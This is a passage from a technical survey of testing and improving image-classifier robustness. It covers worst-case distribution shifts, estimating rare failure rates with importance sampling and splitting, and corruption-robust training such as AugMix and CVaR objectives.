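P(W = 1 | Z) = σ(η(Z))

Here η(Z) is the log odds, and σ converts log odds into a probability. The shifted mechanism is

P_δ(W = 1 | Z) = σ(η(Z) + s(Z; δ))

where the analyst chooses the function s, and δ is a list of parameters. If every parameter is zero, nothing changes. A single parameter can raise the log odds of long exposures equally in all conditions, while separate parameters for bright and dim light allow the exposure rule to change differently in each.

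The parametric robustness set contains every distribution for which the length of δ is at most a chosen limit λ. For continuous factors, the method requires a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions.

Log odds make changes to rare and common conditions easier to compare. Thams and colleagues point out that adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 60% may be plausible, but adding them to 0.01% is a drastic change. An engineer who prefers ordinary frequencies can still ask for fog to become twice as common overall, because exactly one value of a single parameter gives that result.

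#### Estimating the loss and finding the worst shift

Reweighting the existing images gives the expected loss after a shift:

E_δ[ℓ] = E[w × ℓ], with w = P_δ(W | Z) / P(W | Z)

This is importance sampling, which testers also use to estimate rare failure rates. Very large weights are mainly a problem for continuous factors. Thams and colleagues give a simple case in which the mean of a normally distributed variable shifts. By their formulas, when the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the variance of the reweighted estimate is about 1.3 times that of the approximation described below. When it shifts by three, the variance is more than 800 times as large as the approximation's.

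Searching for the worst δ with reweighting is also hard because the loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate it near δ = 0 by a quadratic function:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss changes as the shift begins, and the matrix H shows how that rate itself changes. An analyst can estimate both from the existing images without calculating weights. If s = δ, with one parameter and a two-valued factor, they are

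g = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)]

where cov is the covariance. The gradient is large if errors occur more often with long exposures than with short ones among images taken in the same light. Standard algorithms can quickly find the maximum of a quadratic function within a limit on the length of δ.

The model's overall accuracy on the 1,000 images from the exposure example is 81.7%. With separate parameters for bright and dim light and λ = 2, the worst shift according to the approximation reduces the share of long exposures in dim light from 80% to 36% and raises it in bright light from 10% to 14%. The approximate accuracy under this shift is 79.1%, and the exact accuracy is 79.4%. Calculating the exact accuracy by reweighting means counting each of the 100 short exposures in dim light about 3.2 times, so chance errors on those few images have a large influence on the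 result.

#### The image-classification test

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender labels from face images. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, so that they could simulate any shift and measure the true accuracy after it. The attributes, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, depended on age and gender through a known causal graph. Thams and colleagues searched over shifts with 31 parameters and repeated the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each.

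The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% before any shift. The table gives average accuracy after the worst shifts that each method found, together with the estimates from the validation data:

| | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift found with the approximation: true accuracy | 87.4% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| Estimated with the approximation | 86.3% | 71.1% | 46.6% |
| Estimated by reweighting | 86.3% | 71.5% | 62.5% |
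| Shift found by reweighting: true accuracy | 88.9% | 74.6% | 59.6% |
| Estimated by reweighting | 82.1% | 46.3% | 13.0% |

At λ = 2, the approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting. Thams and colleagues also examined a typical shift found by the approximation. The classifier did worse under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Among other changes, the shift made baldness more common among older women and less common among men, which suggests that the classifier relied on such associations.

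When Thams and colleagues used reweighting for the search as well as the estimate, it greatly overestimated the damage. The search probably favoured shifts that gave large weights to a few misclassified images, much as a model can overfit its training data. Reweighting gave good estimates for shifts found with the approximation, so the best procedure in this test was to search with the approximation and then estimate the loss by reweighting. Searching by reweighting found more damaging shifts only at the largest limits, and its estimates for those shifts were far too pessimistic.

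This test contained no fog, blur or noise. It shows that the search can find harmful combinations of recorded attributes, but not how well the method would work with camera settings or weather. The images also came from a generator, so there were no unrecorded differences between them to affect the estimates.

#### Choosing the limits

In Thams and colleagues' laboratory-test example, the worst-case accuracy depends strongly on the limits placed on the shift. The original accuracy was 75%. With almost no limits, the worst shift was to test only healthy patients, and accuracy fell to 16%. Limiting how differently the testing rates for sick and healthy patients could change raised the worst-case accuracy to 50%, which occurred when no patients were tested. Allowing only a general change that lowered testing by at most 20% raised it to 69%. Thams and colleagues recommend showing each worst shift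 to someone who knows the field and tightening the limits if the shift is unrealistic.

Some other methods take the worst loss over all subsets of a given size. This requires no judgement about mechanisms, but the result can be uninformative. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of images, the worst fifth consists entirely of errors, whatever caused them. A parametric shift at least describes a change that an engineer can judge, such as fewer long exposures in the dark.

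The method can't model a change in how images look when the recorded conditions stay the same. If a manufacturer installs a new sensor that is noisier at the same ISO, reweighting the old images can't reproduce the extra noise. Thams and colleagues also warn that a small worst-case loss may create false confidence if the analyst has left out an important shift.

### Choosing between an audit and a robustness set

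The two methods use similar records but estimate different quantities:

| | Causality-driven audit | Parametric robustness set |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Hard intervention on one factor | Soft intervention on one or more mechanisms |
| Result | Average change in performance between two values | Worst shift within the limits, and the loss under it |
| Judgement required | The causal graph and the two values | The mechanisms that may shift, and by how much |
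| Main use | Deciding which factor to improve | Deciding which changes in use to guard against |

A shift can be damaging even when the ACE is small. In the exposure example, long exposures raise accuracy by 2 points on average, but they raise it by 10 points in dim light and lower it by 6 in bright light. A change in the exposure rule that reduces long exposures mainly in dim light therefore lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. An engineer could also find this by estimating a separate ACE for each light level, which Drenkow and colleagues leave to future work.

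A condition with a large ACE may also have little effect on the expected number of errors. If dense fog lowers accuracy by 30 points but its share of images can rise by at most one percentage point, that rise lowers average accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. Fog would still rank near the top of the audit's list, and an engineer worried about a fatal error in fog would have good reason to leave it there.

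## Estimating how often a model fails in rare conditions

Estimating a failure rate requires a probability distribution over conditions, and a mistake in that distribution makes the estimate wrong. If a model errs on 60% of images in dense fog, and the assumed distribution puts dense fog in 1% of images, the estimate is that these errors affect 0.6% of all images. If the true share of foggy images is 0.1%, they affect 0.06%.

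### Where the frequencies come from

 

*The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that an automated car's perception is safe, suggests using weather bureau data to estimate how often rain, poor visibility and sunlight occur. It requires an upper and a lower bound for each frequency and says that the frequencies may depend on the region where the car operates. If dense fog makes up between 0.5% and 2% of images, a 60% error rate in fog adds between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

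Weather stations record how many hours a condition lasts, though, and a fleet of cars doesn't drive the same distance every hour. Suppose fog is present 2% of the time, always between 6 and 9 in the morning, when the fleet covers 30% of its distance. Fog is then present for 16% of those hours and affects 4.8% of the distance driven, more than twice the figure in the weather record.

Camera metadata describe the images themselves. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) lists exposure settings, capture time, GPS position and use of the flash among the standard EXIF tags. An analyst can use the time and position to look up the weather, and the exposure settings to estimate the light:

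EV₁₀₀ = log₂(F² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

Here F is the f-number of the aperture and t is the exposure time in seconds. An increase of 1 means twice as much light. In the earlier dusk example, the car camera used f/8, 2 milliseconds and ISO 100 in daylight, which gives 15. At dusk it used f/4, 8 milliseconds and ISO 400, which gives 9. The difference of 6 matches the fall in light to 1/64. The formula overestimates the light if the camera has reached its limits and the picture is too dark.

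Photographs often lack metadata such as exposure settings and the time. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) reports such data for only 31% of the images in VOC2007, an older object-detection dataset. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a collection of smartphone photographs, 98% of images have the exposure settings and the time, but the collection only includes photographs that still carry EXIF data. Photographs that keep their metadata may also differ from the rest.

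A test set built to cover many camera settings doesn't show how often each one occurs. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports ISO values from 50 to 3,200 in a set of ordinary Flickr photographs and from 200 to 12,800 in the validation images of ImageNet-ES.

A model can estimate the weather from the image when no weather records exist. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) describes an image by a probability distribution over weather conditions instead of a single label. Detection errors distort frequency estimates most for rare conditions. If 1% of images are foggy, and a fog detector finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the clear ones, it reports fog in 2.9% of images. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the estimate.

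### Image-quality scores as a substitute

A no-reference quality score rates an image without a clean copy for comparison. If such scores predicted errors, an analyst could use them to find the difficult images in a large dataset without metadata. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested whether they do, using ImageNet-C and the classifiers ResNet34, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

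They fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the score whether the classifier is right, then tested it on other images. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is chance. They also compared average score with average accuracy over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The table gives the range over the three classifiers, with the sign of the rank correlation ignored:

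| Score | AUC for single images | Rank correlation over 75 settings |
|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.50–0.52 | 0.01–0.13 |
| BRISQUE | 0.55–0.57 | 0.25–0.43 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.57–0.60 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Total variation | 0.48–0.50 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Task-guided, highest similarity | 0.67–0.69 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Task-guided, highest probability | 0.37–0.60 | 0.94–0.96 |

The first four are standard scores, and they predict errors on single images barely better than chance.

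#### The causal explanation

In Drenkow and Unberath's causal graph, the image X determines both the quality score Q and the classifier's prediction. The prediction and the label together determine correctness M. No arrow leads from Q to M, so changing the score would not change the prediction. Once X is fixed, Q carries no further information about M. They conclude that the graph does not guarantee a useful correlation between Q and M. Such a correlation arises if the score and the classifier rely on the same image features, but the standard scores mostly imitate human ratings and apparently rely on different features from the classifier.

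The weak results don't follow from the graph alone, however, because a common cause often produces a correlation. Fog, for example, could easily lower both the score and the accuracy. Drenkow and Unberath also claim that shared features make Q and M dependent even when X is fixed, but once the image is fixed, so is every feature that a deterministic network calculates from it. The case for different features therefore depends on the experiment.

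#### A task-guided score

Their alternative, ZSCLIP-IQA, uses CLIP to compare the image with the name of each class in the task and takes the highest similarity as the quality score. A foggy picture of a dog should be less similar to "dog" than a clear one is. The method requires no classifier trained on the dataset.

The highest-similarity version worked best for single images. Converting the similarities to probabilities gave an excellent ranking of the 75 settings but an AUC of only 0.37 for ResNet34. Reversing the predictions would give an AUC of 0.63, so the problem may be the regression rather than the similarity score.

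In a more realistic test, only 1% to 20% of the images had a corruption, at severity 3 or below. The highest-similarity score reached an average AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for CLIP-IQA, the next best. But when Drenkow and Unberath fitted a separate regression for each class, every score fell to barely above chance. So much of the advantage probably comes from telling easy classes from difficult ones, not from detecting fog or blur. The score looks useful for ranking corruptions by difficulty, but it can't replace a record of how often they occur.

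### Failure probability, probabilistic robustness and conditional value at risk

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, Op. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a classifier's failure probability as

λ = ∫ 1[the model errs on x] × Op(x) dx

This is the expected loss when each error counts as 1. It is also the share of inputs that the model would get wrong in an endless series of independent inputs from the profile. For rare conditions, a report should give both the error rate within the condition (60% in the fog example) and the share of all inputs on which the condition occurs and the model errs (0.6%).

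Probabilistic robustness concerns the surroundings of one image. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as

PR(x) = P[f(x') = f(x)]

where x' is a randomly perturbed copy of x. By this definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly robust. Other definitions compare the prediction with the correct label, which makes 1 − PR the average loss over perturbations. Zhao also restricts x' to a norm ball, which would exclude most fog, but a tester can sample from a fog distribution in the same way.

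Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the average loss when α = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as α approaches zero. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the error probability is p, CVaR is p / α, up to a limit of 1.

The earlier example had 1,000 equally likely noise patterns, of which 10 fooled one model and 500 fooled another:

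| | 10 patterns cause errors | 500 patterns cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Maximum loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CVaR is more informative when losses vary in size, for example when the loss is the distance by which a car stops too late. CVaR selects cases by loss, whereas the tail definition selects them by rarity, so the worst 5% may include errors in ordinary weather.

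### Three ways to estimate a small probability

Suppose the severity S of a corruption follows a standard normal distribution and a model fails whenever S exceeds 4. The exact failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so we can check each method against it.

#### Plain Monte Carlo

The tester draws N severities from the distribution, runs the model at each, and reports the share of failures. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of samples needed for a relative error ε when the failure probability is μ:

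N = (1 − μ) / (μ × ε²)

A relative error of 10% requires about 3.2 million draws here, about 100 of which will be failures. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same relative error requires 10¹¹ draws.

If a test finds no failures, the estimated failure probability is zero, but the true probability may be higher. With N independent draws, its 95% upper confidence limit is about 3/N.

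#### Importance sampling

The tester draws from another distribution q, the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then counts with the weight p(s) / q(s), where p is the original distribution, and the estimate is the total weight divided by the number of draws. For a proposal centred at 4 with the same standard deviation, the weight is

w(s) = exp(8 − 4s)

About half of the draws now exceed 4. A draw of 4.5 contributes 0.000045, and a draw of 3.7 contributes nothing because the model doesn't fail there. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 450 draws, roughly 7,000 times fewer than with plain sampling.

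In practice, the tester doesn't know where to centre the proposal. Corso and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which finds a good proposal in stages. At each stage, the tester draws a batch, sets a temporary threshold that the most severe 10% exceed, and fits the next proposal to those draws, using their weights. In the example, with very large batches and a fixed standard deviation, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2, and the threshold reaches 4 in the last step.

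#### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into several more common ones:

1. Draw a batch from the original distribution and find the threshold that the top 10% exceed.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
3. Change each copy by small random steps that preserve the original distribution above the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches the failure level, then multiply the shares of survivors.

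In the example, the thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the last batch exceeds 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. If the copies were independent, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 19,000 draws. Real copies resemble one another, so the estimate would need more draws than that.

The method needs no proposal distribution. According to Zhao, it was the basis of the first estimator of probabilistic robustness that treats the model as a black box. The random steps in stage 3 require many extra runs of the model, which is a serious drawback if each run is a slow driving simulation.

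### Missed failure regions and thin tails

Suppose the model also fails when S is below −4, as it might if S measured brightness and the model failed on both very dark and very bright images. The true failure probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The proposal centred at 4 produces a value below −4 only about once in 10¹⁵ draws, so the tester will almost certainly still report 3.2 in 100,000, with a small apparent error. If a draw did land at −4, its weight would be about 26 billion, which would make the estimate far too high.

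Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn of this problem in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* and give a method for finding every region that needs its own proposal distribution. Their guarantees cover inputs drawn from a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, and models made of linear pieces, such as many standard neural networks.

A more general precaution is to mix several proposals, which can include the original distribution. If half of the draws come from the original distribution and the tester computes the weights from the density of the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 2. However, the tester still needs many draws to find a small region that no other proposal covers.

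The proposal's tail can also be too thin. If the proposal has a centre of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights grow without limit as severity increases, and the estimate has infinite variance.

A wrong assumption about the distribution of severities is worse, because more draws can't correct it. Suppose the severities actually follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. This distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so the probability of exceeding 4 is 1.8 in 1,000, about 56 times the normal figure. A record of 500 foggy mornings would contain 0.9 such values on average under the t distribution and 0.02 under the normal. It could easily contain none in either case, so the analyst couldn't tell which assumption was right.

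### An automatic brake in simulation

One missed object in one frame rarely causes a crash, so engineers also want to know how often perception errors combine into an accident. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) studies a simulated car that follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The front car stops abruptly, and a gap below 2 metres counts as a crash.

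Simulated camera images don't look like real ones, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the object detector in their simulation with a perception error model. They ran the detector on real traffic photographs from the KITTI dataset and trained a small network to predict whether the detector would find a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. This network supplies the detection probability at each of the simulation's 100 time steps.

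They then compared three ways of sampling the detections, repeating each ten times:

| Sampling method | Crashes in the final runs | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Fixed 50% detection rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive method used ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn a proposal, then 100 more to compute the estimate. The learned proposal kept the detection rate near its normal level while the cars were far apart and lowered it only when a missed detection could cause a crash. The fixed 50% rate also caused misses that did not contribute to the crash, so the crashes it produced were typically about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than those from the learned proposal.

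The poor proposal had the smaller relative standard error (18% against 76%), even though its estimate was lower by a factor of about 10³³. A small standard error therefore does not prove that an estimate is good. Innes and Ramamoorthy call the adaptive estimates accurate, but they had no true value to compare them with. Their evidence is that the method produced many crashes and that these crashes were relatively likely.

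The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is also not an estimate of the crash risk on a real road. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their error model omits weather, time of day and reflections. These conditions persist from frame to frame, so they can make consecutive misses far more likely. In their introductory example, a detector with 99% accuracy must miss an obstacle in 20 consecutive frames to cause a crash. The probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the misses are independent. If the same 99% average includes 1% of journeys in fog, where the detector misses half of all frames, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, which is 10³² times higher.

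### When the perturbation distribution is unknown

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) defines robustness as the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of allowed distributions, which avoids choosing a single distribution. This measure is at most the robustness under any one distribution in the set and at least the worst-case robustness. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation for a given image, this measure equals worst-case robustness.

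To estimate the minimum, they train a small network to output a mixture of normal distributions from which they sample noise. The training adjusts the noise to make the classifier fail, while a limit of 16/255 applies to each colour value. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report these shares of the originally correct images:

| Type of perturbation | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise | 95–97% |
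| Learned noise distribution | 76.3% |
| Adversarial attacks | 0–3% |

Wang and colleagues' search didn't always find the minimum, although they call the learned figure conservative. They report 84.2% for noise that may depend on the image and 73.3% for noise that can't. The first kind includes the second as a special case, so its minimum can't be higher. The 84.2% figure is therefore too optimistic by at least 10.9 points, and the 73.3% figure may be too optimistic as well.

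The learned distribution also comes from the classifier's weaknesses, not from measurements of real sensor noise. The 76.3% measures how badly one family of distributions can affect the model, and nobody knows whether any camera produces such noise. An engineer with sensor records could make the result more relevant by allowing only distributions that fit those records.

### Searching for failures

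Sometimes a tester only needs examples of failure, for instance to find a weakness before release. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful combinations of corruptions. It uses speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at six levels including zero, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. The classifier, CaiT-S36, correctly classified 86.7% of 10,000 clean images.

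For each combination, they measured the loss of accuracy and the similarity between corrupted and clean images. They searched for combinations on the Pareto front, meaning that no other combination is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the best combinations found so far, mixed and changed their severity levels, and tested the results.

Testing all 1,296 combinations showed that 27 were on the front. With structural similarity as the measure, 18 of these involved more than one corruption. With KID, which compares the statistics of the two image collections, 23 did. Testing only single corruptions would have missed most of the front with either measure. Across four benchmarks, including two on computer code and one on text, the search found the whole front after testing between 36% and 89% of the combinations, so it sometimes skipped only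 a small share of them.

Arif and colleagues assign no probabilities to the combinations, so these 27 don't imply a failure rate of 27 in 1,296. Similarity to the clean image can't replace probability either, because a common condition such as darkness can change an image greatly, while a slight but damaging mixture of blur and noise may never occur.

Corso and colleagues note that a search for the most likely failure can also return many versions of the same one, but a good estimate of the failure rate has to cover all the failures that contribute to it.

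Searching for failures can still help estimate how often they occur. Testers can centre importance-sampling proposals on the failures they find, or assign probabilities to the tested combinations and add up the expected errors. The second method leaves the failure rate uncertain by up to the total probability of the untested combinations, so if that probability is 2%, the uncertainty is up to 2 percentage points.

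## Training models to withstand corruptions

Once testers know which conditions cause errors, developers can change the training to reduce those errors. The most common method is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. Developers can also change the training objective, restrict how parts of the network learn, or start from a model pretrained on far more data.

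### Augmentation as an intervention on the training data

Adding fog to randomly chosen training images makes fog more common without tying it to anything else in the scene. Drenkow and colleagues therefore regard augmentation as a soft intervention.

Such an intervention can weaken misleading associations. Suppose 5% of the images in a training set are foggy, and traffic controllers lower the limit on electronic motorway signs in fog. The signs show 60 in 80% of the foggy images but only 20% of the clear ones, so a model may learn to predict "60" whenever an image is foggy. If software adds fog to a random half of the clear images, the share of 60s among foggy images falls to about 26%. It stays above 20% because the software can't remove the real fog.

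Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, work out when altering a finished image is equivalent to intervening before the camera took it. Let n stand for nuisance features such as fog, c for the features that identify the object, and f for the process that turns both into an image. The condition is

aug(f(n, c)) = f(n*, c)

where aug is the alteration and n* is a new, randomly drawn value of the nuisance features. The altered picture must match the one the camera would have taken under n*, with the object's own features unchanged.

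Mirroring a road sign breaks this condition because it turns a left arrow into a right arrow, which changes the label. But keeping the label is not enough. ImageNet-C's fog function keeps the label, but its fog ignores distance, so no real weather would produce the same picture. Ilse and colleagues give the example of randomly rotating photographs of people and animals, which keeps the label but greatly lowered accuracy, probably because being upright is a useful clue.

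An augmentation that only partly meets the condition can still help. In a small simulation with five nuisance features and five useful ones, adding noise to all the nuisance features worked as well as training on the useful features alone. Training with noise that also damaged some useful features still beat training without noise, as long as the noise covered at least three nuisance features.

#### Choosing augmentations

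Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations when the training images come from several sources, such as different cameras. For each candidate, they train a classifier to identify an image's source, then select the augmentation that makes this hardest. They tested the method on rotated digits, on digits whose colour is a misleading clue, and on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives accuracy on sources absent from training:

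| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected augmentations | All augmentations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On two of the three datasets, using every augmentation was worse than using none. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy the features that identify the object.

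The selection rule depends on a sensible list of candidate alterations, since one that turned every image plain grey would hide the source perfectly. The tests concern rotation, colour and artistic style, so they support the causal account of augmentation but do not show how well the rule would work for fog or blur.

### AugMix and other augmentation methods

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, tries to produce varied images without making them unrecognisable. It alters each training image as follows:

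1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image.
3. Average the three results with random weights.
4. Blend this average with the original, again with a random weight.

AugMix does this twice for each image and trains the model on the original and both altered copies. The loss is

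L = −log p₀(correct label) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the original and the two copies, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree:

JS = ⅓ × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ M), with KL(p ‖ M) = Σ p × log(p / M)

M is the average of the three predictions, and the second sum runs over the labels. Suppose the model gives "50" a probability of 0.9 on the original and one copy but 0.6 on the other copy, and gives the remaining probability to "60". The average for "50" is 0.8, and JS is about 0.06. JS would be zero if all three predictions were identical, even if they were wrong, so training still needs the first term to teach the model the right answer.

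Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On CIFAR-10-C, a network with ordinary training had a 26.9% error rate. Random chains of operations alone reduced it to 17.0%. Averaging several chains lowered it further to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term brought it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of the images.

They also compared AugMix with other methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50. AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy, while Patch Uniform adds noise to random parts of the image. Style transfer repaints training images in the style of other pictures, which makes texture a less reliable clue. The last four columns give corruption errors relative to AlexNet:

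| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80.6 | 79 | 84 | 75 | 79 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 | 67 | 81 | 75 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 | 69 | 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Style transfer | 27.2% | 73.3 | 69 | 76 | 69 | 69 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 58 |
| AugMix and style transfer | 25.2% | 64.9 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 52 |

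AugMix lowered error on both clean and corrupted images. Adding style transfer improved robustness further but raised clean error above that of ordinary training. AugMix helped least against fog and brightness changes, where AutoAugment did better. AugMix also made predictions steadier, lowering the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4%.

The size of AugMix's gain depends on the comparison. The ordinary ResNet-50 in this table has an mCE of 80.6, but Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 76.7 for the same type of network with the same clean error. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.7 for ordinary training and 72.8 for AugMix, a gain of 3.9 points instead of the 12.2 in this table. Differences in training settings probably explain much of the discrepancy.

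Other methods use learned noise. A second network learns to generate noise that makes the classifier err, and the classifier trains on that noise. One such method produced the 11-point gain on ImageNet-C reported in the review by Drenkow and colleagues. Three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are types of noise, which favours such methods.

PRIME, from 2022, randomly changes the colour, shape and frequency content of training images, drawing the changes from maximum-entropy distributions. These are the most spread-out distributions that satisfy limits set by the designer, such as a maximum strength, and they otherwise favour no particular corruption.

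All of these methods date from 2022 or earlier, and ordinary training has since improved. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which is better than AugMix's original score.

### What carries over to other corruptions

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories. The networks did better than people on the exact distortions they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

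The uniform-noise images were also grey, with contrast reduced to 30%, so accuracy on them depended on more than tolerance for noise. Laugros and colleagues later found that robustness to one type of noise or blur did carry over to others, but they used milder perturbations than Geirhos and colleagues, who trained networks on images with up to 95% of the pixels turned black or white. A network trained on such extreme images may learn to depend on the exact form of the noise, but neither group tested this explanation.

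Mintun studied transfer more systematically with 512 augmentation schemes, consisting of every combination of nine basic operations. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is

distance = min over samples a of ‖F(a) − F(c)‖

where F(a) is the average change that alteration a causes in a network's internal features, and F(c) is the same quantity averaged over samples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest of 100,000 sampled alterations, so a scheme counts as similar if even a few of its images resemble the corruption.

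For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Some augmentations clearly resemble corruptions. Averaging shifted copies of a photograph produces an effect like motion blur, and solarising, which inverts bright colours, creates bright pixels like those in impulse noise. Researchers can therefore leave blur and noise out of the training set, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and still train on something similar. This may explain part of AugMix's large gain on motion blur.

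The distance did not predict errors well for brightness. Mintun suggests that brightness varies so much between ordinary images that the average change in features represents it poorly.

#### What this means for benchmark scores

A gain on ImageNet-C may reflect general robustness or just a chance similarity between the augmentation and the 15 test corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar helps distinguish the two because its corruptions were chosen to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues added their method to 11 combinations of networks and training procedures. They report that it improved mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar, where four of the combinations got slightly worse.

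AugMix did better on this check. In the same paper, it improved mCE over ordinary training by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. A method whose augmentations resemble some of the test corruptions can evidently still produce broader robustness, so developers should look at both scores.

Averaging over several benchmarks can also make an evaluation look broader than it is. Yang and colleagues average results from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNetV2-C, but ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C apply the same 15 corruptions to different photographs.

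### Objectives that give more weight to the tail

Augmentation changes the images but usually leaves the objective as an average. A developer can instead minimise CVaR, the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. A standard formula makes this suitable for training:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] / α }

Here ℓ is the loss on an image and t is a threshold. At the best t, roughly a fraction α of the losses lie above it, and only those images affect the next update to the model. In a batch of 100 images with α = 5%, the model learns from about five, which makes training noisier. If 1% of the labels are wrong, mislabelled images could make up a fifth of the images the model learns from.

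The hardest images can come from common conditions. In the first section's example, Model A erred on 2% of clear and 60% of foggy images, and Model B on 1.3% and 80%. With a loss of 1 per error, the CVaR for the worst 5% of images is 0.52 for A and 0.42 for B, so minimizing CVaR also selects B, the model that is worse in fog. A developer who cares about fog should first average the loss within each weather condition and then compare the models on the worst conditions. This selects A, whose error rate is 20 points lower than B's in fog and 0.7 points higher on clear images.

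#### Probabilistically robust learning

Robey applies a tail objective to random changes of each image. Probabilistically robust learning minimises the average over images of

u(x) = the smallest u for which P[ℓ(f(x'), y) > u] ≤ ρ

where x' is a randomly perturbed copy of the image x, y is its label, and ρ is the share of perturbations that the developer is willing to ignore. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely noise patterns, 10 caused errors in one model and 500 in another. With ρ = 5%, u is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

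This quantile is hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm uses CVaR, which is never smaller than the quantile:

1. Draw several random perturbations of each training image and calculate the losses.
2. Adjust a threshold for each image until about a fraction ρ of its losses exceed it.
3. Change the model to reduce the losses above the threshold.

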